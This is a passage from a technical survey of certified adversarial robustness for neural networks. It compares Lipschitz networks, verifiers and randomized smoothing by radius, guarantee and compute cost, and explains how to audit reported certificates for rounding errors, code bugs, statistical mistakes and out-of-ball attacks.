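Mirman, Baader and Vechev prove more broadly that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness property of those points that IBP cannot prove. These theorems concern exact functions or properties chosen to suit the network. Baader, Mirman and Vechev prove that for any continuous function, some network approximates it as closely as desired and has almost exact interval bounds. That network may be very large, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will find it.

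Changing the architecture can also avoid these limits. In an ℓ∞-distance network, each neuron computes the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a stored vector, plus a constant. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* proves that two layers are enough to certify every training image at radius r if training images from different classes are at least 2r apart. The first layer stores the training images, and each class's score is minus the distance to its nearest stored image. On a training image, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at most −2r, so the margin is at least 2r. Dividing by 2L, where the Lipschitz constant L is 1, gives a radius of r. Such a network memorises its training set, so the theorem does not imply good accuracy on new images.

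### Information beyond the vote

Cohen and colleagues' formula is tight, so more samples can never certify a radius larger than the one it gives. Certifying a larger radius requires information that rules out the worst-case base classifier, which switches abruptly from class A to class B.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) uses the base network's Lipschitz constant L and averages the network's class probabilities over the noise instead of counting votes. A probability with Lipschitz constant L cannot fall from 1 to 0 over a distance shorter than 1/L, so it cannot switch abruptly.

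The gain depends on how 1/L compares with the noise level σ. In the standard proof, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, or 8.3 when σ = 0.12. With L = 4, the formula of Delattre and colleagues lowers this bound to 7.0 where the smoothed probability is 50%, which would allow a radius about 18% larger locally. With σ = 0.5, the gain is only 1%, because the noise already blurs the boundary over a wider distance than the Lipschitz constant requires.

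A valid certificate also needs a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L. For a ResNet-110 trained with noise at σ = 0.5, Delattre and colleagues estimated a local constant of 19, but the product of the layers' constants was about 10 billion, which is too large to give any gain. For LiResNet, which is designed to have a small constant, the product was 6, and the local gain at σ = 0.12 would be about 8%. The improvements in certified accuracy that Delattre and colleagues report rely on estimated constants, so, as they acknowledge, the improvements are not guaranteed.

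The runner-up's vote share is also useful, but it requires a valid confidence bound. Delattre and colleagues give a counterexample to Voráček's method, which splits α between one bound for the winner and one for the runner-up. Several classes might be the true runner-up, so the upper bounds have to hold for all of them at once. The counterexample casts doubt on the larger average radius that Voráček reported. Dividing α equally among all the classes is safe but wasteful when there are 1,000 of them. Delattre and colleagues use a first sample to merge the rarer classes into one group, which typically leaves three to five groups to share α.

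*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds votes from a second noise distribution, which can greatly increase the certified radius. In the earlier one-input example, the base classifier outputs B only between −0.613 and 0.613, and the vote at σ = 1 certified a radius of just 0.1. Sampling again with σ = 0.2 gives B 99.8% of the votes. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the interval around zero is the only region that gives B exactly 46% of the votes at σ = 1 and 99.8% at σ = 0.2. Moving x away from zero only increases A's share, so the two exact vote shares together prove that the smoothed classifier's radius is infinite.

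With finite samples and many inputs, the gain is smaller and takes more computation. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they call mild, double sampling can certify an ℓ2 radius that grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of input coordinates. Dividing by √d would then give an ℓ∞ radius that does not shrink as d grows. This is consistent with the limits on ℓ∞ smoothing, which apply to certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the same vote shares.

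## Choosing a method for a required radius and a compute budget

A method has to meet the application's requirements before its cost matters. Working through the requirements in this order rules out unsuitable methods early:

1. Fix the norm and the radius. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 calls for a verifier or a network built for ℓ∞, because smoothing would have to certify an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 favours smoothing, which has certified more than twice as many images as LipNeXt.
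2. Decide which errors are tolerable. If the guarantee must not depend on chance, only Lipschitz networks and verifiers qualify. If attackers can choose which inputs to submit, a marginal guarantee is not enough.
3. Set the longest acceptable response time. Brau and colleagues rule out complete verification for real-time use on networks of practical interest, and consider relaxed verifiers still too slow.
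4. Decide whether the network can change. A verifier can certify an existing network as it is. Smoothing replaces the network's prediction with a majority vote, and a Lipschitz network needs its own training.
5. Measure the certified accuracy of each remaining method at the required radius on a few hundred held-out inputs. Discard any that certify too few, and compare the total cost of the rest.

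| Route | Norm | Architecture | Guarantee | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | mainly ℓ2; ℓ∞ with special designs such as SortNet | built and trained under the constraint; no transformers at useful radii yet | deterministic | one forward pass |
| Bounding and search | mainly ℓ∞; ℓ2 in some tools | existing networks with supported operations, preferably trained for certification | deterministic | from two forward passes (intervals) to minutes or hours (exact search) |
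| Randomized smoothing | ℓ2; ℓ∞ only at small radii | any, preferably trained on noise or combined with a denoiser | probabilistic, for the majority vote | roughly 1,000 to 100,000 forward passes |

### Total cost

For N inputs, the total compute is

total cost = T + N × c

where T is the one-off cost of training and calibration, and c is the cost of each certificate. A method with a higher T and a lower c becomes the cheaper one once N exceeds the difference in T divided by the difference in c.

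For RRISE, the surrogate network that predicts the vote, most of T comes from the 10,000 noisy copies that Park and colleagues ran for every training image. Ordinary smoothing in their comparison also uses 10,000 copies per input, so RRISE breaks even when the number of certified inputs reaches the number of training images, about 50,000 for CIFAR-10 and 100,000 for Tiny ImageNet. These figures match what they report. Against a competitor that averages 5,883 copies per input, the formula gives about 85,000 inputs on CIFAR-10, but they report 210,000, and the formula doesn't account for the difference.

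Each retraining of the network incurs most of T again, so N should include only the inputs certified before the next update.

The most quoted value of c for smoothing, 110 seconds per ImageNet image, comes from a 2019 test on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Newer measurements are similar. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) reports 27.09 seconds on four V100 GPUs, or 108 GPU-seconds. Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds on an A100 with 100,000 copies. The A100 is much faster than the RTX 2080 Ti, but they certified a vision transformer, which needs more computation per copy than the ResNet-50 used in the 2019 test. The budgets below use 123.5 seconds as the time on one GPU.

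The noisy copies are independent, so splitting them across 124 GPUs could produce a certificate in about a second, though the total computation would stay the same. A small device working alone must process every copy itself. For one CIFAR-10 image, Lin and colleagues measured 33 to 92 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano and 4 to 12 minutes on a Raspberry Pi 4, depending on the network.

### An offline audit of 10,000 images

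Response time hardly matters in an audit, so the slower methods are practical. Certifying 10,000 ImageNet images by ordinary smoothing takes 343 GPU-hours, or about 43 hours on eight GPUs. Lin and colleagues measured 24.9 seconds per image with Voráček's betting method, which reduces the total to 69 GPU-hours. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was almost the same, at 45.6% compared with 45.4%. For CIFAR-10, the betting method reduces the total from 27 to 3.3 GPU-hours.

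Smoothing is the wrong choice if the audit has to assess an existing network as deployed, because smoothing's certificate covers only the majority vote. A verifier can assess the deployed network, but its time limit largely determines how much compute it uses. In the six-network test, the verifier timed out on 6.58% of images for the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. At 1,000 seconds each, those 658 images take 183 hours and yield no certificates. A limit of 100 seconds would cut that to 18 hours, but some proofs that finish under the longer limit would also time out.

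An audit that only reports a percentage can use fewer images. With certified accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images and 1.1 points for 2,000. The smaller sample takes a fifth of the compute, and the rest could be used to test a second noise level or a larger network.

### A service that certifies a million images a day

At 123.5 seconds per image, certifying a million ImageNet images a day would occupy about 1,430 GPUs around the clock. The 2019 figure gives about 1,270. Using 20 times fewer samples would reduce the first count to 71. At the 24.9 seconds per image that Lin and colleagues measured for the betting method, the count would be 288. These counts assume steady traffic. If the busiest hour has three times the average load, the service needs three times as many GPUs or a queue.

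A small radius needs far fewer copies. With σ = 0.5, an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 requires proof that the winning class has at least 61% of the votes. An image passes with 100,000 copies if the winning class's measured share is above about 61.5%, and with 2,000 copies if it is above about 64.4%. Only images between these two values benefit from the extra 98,000 copies.

The table compares four options at that radius. The ProxC and smoothing results come from Zargarbashi and colleagues and are for a ResNet-50. The GPU counts are based on 1.2 milliseconds per forward pass, except for LipNeXt, where its training time per image, about 6.7 milliseconds, is used as an upper limit.

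| Method | Passes per image | GPUs needed | Certified accuracy at 0.14 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2,000 copies | 2,000 | 29 | 56.1% | probabilistic, for each input |
| ProxC with fallback to smoothing | 829 | 12 | not reported | marginal |
| ProxC alone | 51 | 0.7 | 48.5% | marginal |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | under 0.1 | 41.2% | deterministic |

LipNeXt is the best choice here if certifying 41% of images is enough. Training it also takes little compute relative to smoothing at this volume, since an epoch takes 2.4 GPU-hours on newer hardware and one day of smoothing with 100,000 copies takes about 34,000. The choice is harder at radius 1.0, where the rRCM-B classifier with 10,000 copies certifies 45.2% of images but would need about 70 GPUs, while LipNeXt certifies only 22.4% but still needs less than a tenth of a GPU.

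The number of false certificates also grows with the number issued. With a failure probability α of 0.1%, a million certificates a day could include up to 1,000 false ones on average. Lowering α to one in a million reduces that limit to one a day and only doubles the number of unanimous votes needed for a given radius, because that number is proportional to log(1/α).

ProxC's 5% limit would allow up to 50,000 false approvals a day, and most of them may fall in a few classes. On ImageNet at radius 0.12, Zargarbashi and colleagues found a false approval rate of zero in the best 100 classes and 4.3% in the worst 100. They suggest using ProxC for auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness and deciding which inputs to pass to a slower certifier.

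### A small control network, proved safe once

Exact verification works best on controllers with only a few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance networks, which have five. For problems 136 to 146 in the ACAS Xu benchmark, Ladner and colleagues list α,β-CROWN at 1.4 to 1.6 seconds per proof and 0.3 seconds per counterexample. Another verifier, nnenum, took less than 0.8 seconds on each problem. In the 2025 results from Kaulen and colleagues, the fastest tool typically took 1.4 to 2.9 seconds on similar problems.

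A controller has to behave safely over its whole operating range, so a certified radius around one input is not enough. Its inputs also have different units, such as distances and angles, so engineers specify a separate range for each instead of a single radius. If they divide the operating range into 10,000 boxes and each box takes 1.5 seconds, the proof takes about four hours on one machine. Even if every box took the competition's full 116 seconds, the proof would take 13 days.

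The proof takes only a few hours and has to be repeated only after retraining, so there is little reason to accept a looser bound or a probabilistic guarantee. Effort is better spent on specifying the safety property correctly and covering every state the controller can encounter.

### Where the curve flattens

A plot of certified accuracy at the required radius against compute per input shows how much accuracy more compute would add. A single long run can provide most of the curve. For smoothing, you can store the votes in order and recompute the certificates from the first 1,000, the first 10,000 and so on. For a verifier, you can record how long each proof took and count how many finished within each shorter time limit. The votes used to choose a sample count should come from held-out images, so that the sample count for the final certificates is fixed in advance.

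This table applies the method to ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, using the LipNeXt results and the rRCM results of Lei and colleagues. The last column is the increase in GPU time from the row above divided by the increase in the share of images certified.

| Certifier | Seconds per image | Certified accuracy at 1.0 | GPU time per additional certified image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | under 0.01 | 22.4% | – |
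| rRCM-B, 10,000 copies | 6 | 45.2% | 26 seconds |
| rRCM-B, 100,000 copies | 53 | 45.6% | 3.3 hours |
| rRCM-B-Deep, 100,000 copies | 101 | 51.2% | 14 minutes |

The curve flattens and then rises again because more copies of each image barely help rRCM-B, but a larger network does help. It therefore makes sense to skip the third row and compare rRCM-B-Deep directly with rRCM-B at 10,000 copies, which gives 26 GPU-minutes per additional image. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how valuable a certificate is to the application.

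Based on the table, rRCM-B-Deep with 10,000 copies is also worth testing as a faster option. It would take about 10 seconds per image, and if it lost as little accuracy as the smaller network did, it would still certify almost 51% of images.

### Spending more on high-risk inputs

Some inputs need a stronger guarantee than others. Suppose 1% of the service's million daily images are high-risk, perhaps because they authorise large payments. Giving those 10,000 images the full 123.5-second certificate takes about 14 GPUs. Using ProxC alone for the rest takes less than one, so the whole service needs about 15 GPUs instead of 1,430.

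The risk level should come from information the attacker cannot change, such as the size of the payment. If a network assigns it from the image, a small perturbation might move a high-risk image into the group that gets less compute.

Combining two certifiers can cause a similar problem. Suppose a service returns a Lipschitz network's label when its radius is large enough, and a smoothed classifier's label otherwise. A perturbation could switch an image from one classifier to the other, and the two may disagree, so neither certificate covers the combined system. The verifier cascades of Maleki, Adibi and colleagues avoid this because all their verifiers certify the same network. When a system chooses between classifiers, Sun and colleagues propose certifying the choice by smoothing, as Dual Randomized Smoothing does for the noise level. They point out that the selected classifier can also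 have a deterministic certificate.

Running a fast certifier first, and a slow one only when the fast one fails, saves less compute as the radius grows because the fast one fails more often. ProxC rejected 40% of ImageNet images at radius 0.14 and 75% at radius 0.5, which raised the average from 829 to 1,512 passes per image. Attackers can also overload a service by submitting only images that ProxC rejects, each of which takes 2,001 passes, 2.4 times the average at radius 0.14. The service therefore needs a cap on fallback requests and a rule for handling inputs above the cap.

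### Inputs without a certificate

In the service example, smoothing with 2,000 copies leaves 30% of images uncertified at radius 0.14, or about 300,000 a day. Many of them may be robust, and most are probably not under attack. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would take more than 100 full-time staff, so human review is realistic only for the high-risk images. For the others, the service can return the label marked as uncertified, ask for another photograph or decline to answer.

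A certificate of radius r on a received image guarantees that the original gets the same label, provided the attacker moved it by no more than r. But if the classifier declines to answer without such a certificate, an attacker may be able to make it decline by reducing the radius below r. With a Lipschitz bound, or with smoothing and an exact vote share, moving an image by a distance s reduces its radius by at most s. An original with a radius of at least 2r therefore keeps a radius of at least r after any attack that moves it by no more than r.

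A service that answers only certified inputs should therefore check its results at twice the required radius. In tests by Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing certified 64.9% of ImageNet images at radius 0.25 and 54.7% at radius 0.5. If the required radius is 0.25, the service would answer about 65% of unperturbed images, but would be sure to answer only about 55% under attack.

In an audit, attacks can show that some uncertified images are not robust. For a controller, engineers can split an undecided box further, exclude it from the permitted operating range, or have a simpler backup controller take over in that region.

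## Checking a reported certificate

A certified radius can be wrong even when the theorem behind it is right, and a correct radius may not cover the attacks that matter. It makes sense to check a reported certificate in this order:

1. Check the arithmetic. Warning signs are a radius that changes when you rewrite the network without changing its outputs, and one that disappears once rounding errors are counted.
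2. Check the statistics. The claim fails if the stated failure probability α doesn't cover every image, retry and choice behind it.
3. Attack the classifier inside the claimed radius. A single change of label refutes the certificate for that input.
4. Compare the certified ball with what an attacker could do. The certificate doesn't help if a realistic attack lies outside the ball.

### Errors in the certifier's code

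Proofs of certified radii assume real numbers, while programs use floating point, which rounds most results. Even the exact formula for a linear classifier can therefore give a radius that is too large. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) moved inputs towards the decision boundary by the computed radius, then searched the neighbouring floating-point values. They found label changes inside the computed radius in over half of their attacks on random linear classifiers. Attacks succeeded at rates of up to 23% for a linear classifier on MNIST and up to 15% for a neural network with radii from a verifier. For these figures, they measured the length of the perturbation with ordinary software. When they used a proven upper limit on the length instead, fewer attacks succeeded, but some still did.

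To account for rounding errors, Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up at every step. Subtracting a small constant from every radius isn't reliable, because the errors in these experiments ranged from 10⁻¹³ to 10³. Some attacks worked even after a reduction of 0.1.

Programming mistakes can do more damage than rounding. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a Lipschitz certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for proving that code meets its specification. Along the way they found three flaws in the reference implementation of GloRo, the Lipschitz training method with the extra class ⊥:

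- For layers with small weights, a bug made the computed Lipschitz constant far too small.
- The code certified any input with equal scores for all classes, at every radius, although a tiny change can break such a tie.
- For extremely small weights, rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of zero, which implies an infinite radius.

They exploited the first flaw by taking an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halving the weights of the second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. This barely affects the true Lipschitz constant, but the code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the code had certified all 8,682.

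An auditor can test for these flaws. Halving one layer's weights and biases and doubling the next layer's weights leaves a ReLU network's outputs unchanged, so its radii shouldn't change. An input with tied scores should get a radius of zero. A linear classifier should never get a radius above the one from the exact formula.

Ensuring soundness need not greatly reduce the number of images certified. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the verified program certified 95.74% of images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified one. Attacks showed that at most 97.46% could be robust at that radius.

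### Why power iteration inflates radii

Power iteration, the usual way to estimate a spectral norm, can inflate radii even without a bug. It starts from a random vector v and repeatedly replaces v with WᵀWv, which turns v towards the direction that W stretches most. It then returns ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. The spectral norm is the largest possible value of this ratio, so the estimate is too low until v has converged. L is the product of the layers' estimates, so it is too low as well, which makes the radius, margin/(√2 · L), too large. If the estimate for each of twenty layers is 2% too low, L is 33% too low and the radius is 50% too large.

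Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Starting from W₀ = W, it computes

Wₖ = Wₖ₋₁ᵀ Wₖ₋₁

Each step squares the spectral norm, so ‖W‖₂ is at most the 2ᵏ-th root of ‖Wₖ‖_F. The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the others. A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has a true norm of 2. The table starts power iteration from v = (1, 1).

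| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Power iteration starting from v = (0, 1) would return 1 no matter how long it ran, so the radius would be twice as large as it should be. Exactly orthogonal layers avoid this problem because every v gives a ratio of 1.

Tobler and colleagues ran Gram iteration with exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the first layer of their CIFAR-10 network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) instead computes the large matrix products in 64-bit floating point and adds a proven bound on the rounding error. This reduced the time for the whole network to 19.5 seconds and gave almost identical bounds.

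### When the network itself rounds

A certifier that makes no rounding errors can still issue a wrong certificate for a network that runs in floating point. Rounding can make the network's outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are, so the network has no Lipschitz constant.

Murray looked for false certificates from the verified certifier on Tobler and colleagues' three networks. Each network gave different labels to some pairs of inputs that were within a certified distance of each other, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search over ordinary 8-bit images found no such pairs at the radii normally used for these networks, such as 0.3 on MNIST.

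Someone who controls the weights can make rounding errors large enough to produce false certificates. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it with the biases of the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy stayed at 98.3%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found another image within that radius that the network labelled differently. Similar tampering with the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

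Murray's own certifier accounts for this by requiring a larger margin. With Lᵢ as the Lipschitz constant of the lead over class i, it certifies a radius ε only if, for every wrong class i,

lead over class i > Lᵢ · ε + rounding error at the input + rounding error anywhere in the ball

The table gives the share of test inputs certified, whether or not the label is correct. EMNIST consists of handwritten characters, and HIGGS is a physics dataset with 28 numbers per input. The results in the last column use a 64-bit run of the same network to measure part of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case.

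| Network | ℓ2 radius | Real arithmetic assumed | Worst-case rounding | Partly measured rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

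The worst-case method reduces the share of inputs certified by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points on five of the six networks and by 27.2 points on the CIFAR-10 network. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 one but loses only 1.2 points, so network size doesn't explain the difference. The rounding bound grows with the norm of the input vector, which is about 207 times the certified radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for EMNIST. Most of the lost certificates are probably true, since measuring the rounding error recovers about half of them.

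All these networks run in 32-bit arithmetic. At 64 bits, allowing for rounding did not weaken the results, but at 16 bits the method certified nothing. Many large networks run at 16 bits for speed, although GPUs often add up the products at 32 bits. Murray leaves that case to future work. A machine-checked proof covers the mathematics but not the Python program that applies it.

According to Murray, several leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum, assume real arithmetic throughout. A simple precaution for their certificates is to run the network at both 32 and 64 bits. If the scores differ by an amount close to the slack in the certificate, the certificate isn't reliable.

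Rounding can also break randomized smoothing. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, use a one-input base classifier that outputs A whenever

(x − a) + a = x, with a = 210/255

Rounding error can make a reported certificate false. Suppose a classifier labels an input x by testing whether subtracting a fixed number a and adding it back returns exactly x. In real arithmetic it always does. In floating point, practically every noisy copy of a passes the test, because adding the noise to a has already rounded off the last digits. Noisy copies of 0 keep those digits, and only 46% of them pass, so the majority label changes at 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around a, even though 0 is only 0.82 away.

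Voráček and Hein extended this trick to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images sorted into two classes. Their classifier had 100% certified accuracy at radius 3, yet every image had an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company could build such a classifier to pass a test on known images. Keeping the test images secret would prevent this, as would a sound version of smoothing. Ordinary networks don't seem to have this problem, since the sound version gave very similar certificates for the networks tested. The sound version takes almost no extra time on images, so there is little reason not to use it.

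### Statistical mistakes

Standard randomized smoothing cannot certify a radius larger than σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), where σ is the noise level, n is the sample count and α is the allowed failure probability. If a paper reports these three values, a reader can compute the limit and reject any larger radius.

The usual α of 0.001 applies to one image. If each of 10,000 certificates has a 0.1% chance of being false, at least one is almost certainly false. Claiming with 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 hold requires α = 10⁻⁷ for each. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, the smaller α lowers the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. A marginal guarantee is weaker still, because α then limits only the average error rate over inputs.

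Because segmentation networks label every pixel, false certificates can accumulate within a single image. A 1024 × 1024 image has over a million pixels, so α = 0.001 per pixel would allow about a thousand false certificates. Massena and colleagues describe SegCertify, a method that controls α for the whole image and abstains on uncertain pixels.

Retries also raise the failure probability. If α is 0.1% and someone certifies each image with ten random seeds and keeps the largest radius, it can reach 1%. Reusing the same noise vectors for every image doesn't raise the expected number of false certificates, but one unlucky draw can make many of them false at once. Reuse is also dangerous in a deployed system if attackers can learn the vectors, because they can then search for an image on which those vectors give a misleading vote.

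Voráček and Hein point out that the base classifier's output must not depend on earlier inputs or outputs. Their example is a classifier that returns one class for the first million calls and another afterwards. A network with batch normalisation left in training mode breaks the same rule, because each noisy copy's label then depends on the other copies in the batch.

The noise used in certification may be faulty. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, changed one bit in every 64 inside a random number generator, which caused robustness to be misstated by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the standard randomness tests of NIST, the US standards institute. A better check is to repeat the certification with an independently obtained generator. At a vote share of 90%, the shares from two runs of 100,000 noisy copies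 should agree to within about half a percentage point.

The denominator of the accuracy has to include images on which the classifier abstains. When Cohen and colleagues predicted ImageNet classes from 100 noisy copies of each image, the classifier was correct on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. Leaving out the abstentions would raise the accuracy to 74%.

### Attacking inside the radius

An attack has to target the classifier that the certificate covers. For smoothing, it has to change the majority vote, not just fool the base network, and the new vote needs its own confidence bound. A few successful attacks are consistent with a valid smoothing method, since α = 0.001 allows an average of ten false certificates in 10,000, but 25 would be very hard to explain by chance. For a deterministic method, one successful attack is enough to show an error in the proof, the code or the arithmetic.

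Before reporting a violation, an auditor should recompute the length of the perturbation with exact arithmetic, as Murray did for every pair. Standard attacks will usually miss violations caused by rounding, because these can lie extremely close to the edge of the ball.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a certificate is correct. *SoundnessBench* (2024) shows this with 26 networks trained to be wrong at 206 chosen points but robust on most other inputs, so attacks are unlikely to find the errors. Because the counterexamples are known in advance, the benchmark can expose a verifier that wrongly reports a proof. For the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues included a version of the benchmark in which every problem had a counterexample, so any reported proof was probably a bug. Ladner and colleagues list a residual network in the 2026 version. Running a verifier on these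 problems tests its soundness better than attacking the network it certified.

### Attacks outside the ball

Many realistic changes are far too large for an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ certificate to cover. Turning a 5 × 5 patch of a CIFAR-10 image from black to white changes the image by √75, or about 8.7, in ℓ2 distance, while typical certified radii are below 1. Shifting an image of the same size with one-pixel-wide vertical black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every value by the full range. That is an ℓ2 distance of 55.4, though a person would hardly notice the shift. Rotations cause the same problem. An attacker can also switch to a norm in which the certificate guarantees very little.

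An attacker may also have changed the input before it reached the classifier, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. The certified radius is then measured from the altered image. If the attacker has moved an image by 1.0 and the classifier certifies a radius of 0.5, the certified label may be the one the attacker wanted.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, build on this point to argue that certification does not yet imply security. Both clean and attacked images can have a certificate, so having one doesn't show whether an image has been attacked. They conclude that only the absence of a certificate is reliably informative.

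They also argue that certificates can make matters worse. An attacker who sees the radius knows where not to search, so they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. Users who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other protections, which would make certification "security theater". Current radii are also often too small to rule out changes that people can't see.

Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They accept this but expect the promise of a guarantee to make people complacent. The second is that certification is still a research tool for experts who know its limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that people without this expertise will also rely on the results.

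The concern that a reported certificate helps attackers is weaker when they can't move an image by more than the certified radius, because the model then gives the changed image the same label as the original. Cullen and colleagues agree that the prediction stays constant in this case, so the disagreement is about whether anything enforces the limit. The physics of a sensor might bound its noise, but nothing bounds the changes made by someone who can upload any file. The concern matters most when attackers can't access the model, since anyone with a copy can compute the certificates themselves.

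### Radii for segmentation, regression and text

A segmentation network can get some pixels wrong without failing, so Massena and colleagues define its radius as the smallest perturbation that pushes a chosen measure, such as pixel accuracy, below a chosen level. With a Lipschitz network, the whole image shares one perturbation budget. If the pixels have individual radii r₁, r₂ and so on, an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε can change a set of them only if

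the sum of their rᵢ² is at most ε²

For four pixels with radii of 0.2 and ε = 0.3, each pixel's label could change on its own. Changing three labels would require a perturbation of √0.12, or about 0.35, so at least two pixels keep their labels. Sorting the pixels by radius and counting how many fit into the budget, starting with the smallest, gives a bound on the worst-case accuracy.

For regression, the output is a number, and a certificate limits how far it can move. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, average the network's output over Gaussian noise. If C is the variance of the output over the noisy copies, the average moves by less than a tolerance t within

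R = σ √(log(1 + t²/C))

Suppose a network predicts an angle and its output has a standard deviation of 5 degrees under noise. For a tolerance of 10 degrees, the certified radius is σ√(log 5), or 1.27σ. Measuring the slope of the average output can increase this radius to 1.39σ if the slope is zero, and to 2σ if it is as steep as the variance allows.

An auditor should check that C is an upper confidence bound and not just the sample variance. Such a bound requires some limit on the possible outputs, since rare extreme values might never appear in the sample. The auditor should also check which output the certificate is centred on. Zhang and Frank point out that two earlier methods guarantee closeness to the base network's output, although the deployed system returns the smoothed one.

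For text, the natural radius is a number of edits, meaning deletions, insertions and substitutions of words or word fragments. Gaussian noise isn't defined for words, so some methods add it to the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaptDel* that the resulting certificates typically don't cover edits of any size. Their method instead classifies many copies of the text with words deleted at random and takes a majority vote.

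Suppose the procedure deletes each word with probability 90%, and an attacker replaces r words. The procedure deletes all the replaced words with probability 0.9ʳ, leaving the same text as it would from the original. Class A's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9ʳ. If A starts with 95%, it keeps its majority after any five replacements, and even a unanimous vote guarantees a majority after only six. A higher deletion rate allows more replacements but gives the classifier fewer words to use.

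Longer texts can tolerate higher deletion rates, so AdaptDel adjusts the rate to the length of the text. Huang and colleagues report that the median number of texts a certificate covers rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-word text and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, that increase amounts to only about five more edits, because each additional replacement multiplies the number of covered texts by about a million.

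These certificates apply to classifiers. To apply them to a language model that writes text, one can first sort its answers into classes such as harmful and harmless, as in the earlier work on smoothing vision-language models. An edit certificate would then guarantee that the answer stays in the same class when a few words of the request change, but not when someone rephrases the whole request or adds a paragraph to it. Deterministic verifiers are much further from handling language models, which have billions of parameters, while the transformers in the 2026 competition had fewer than 80,000.
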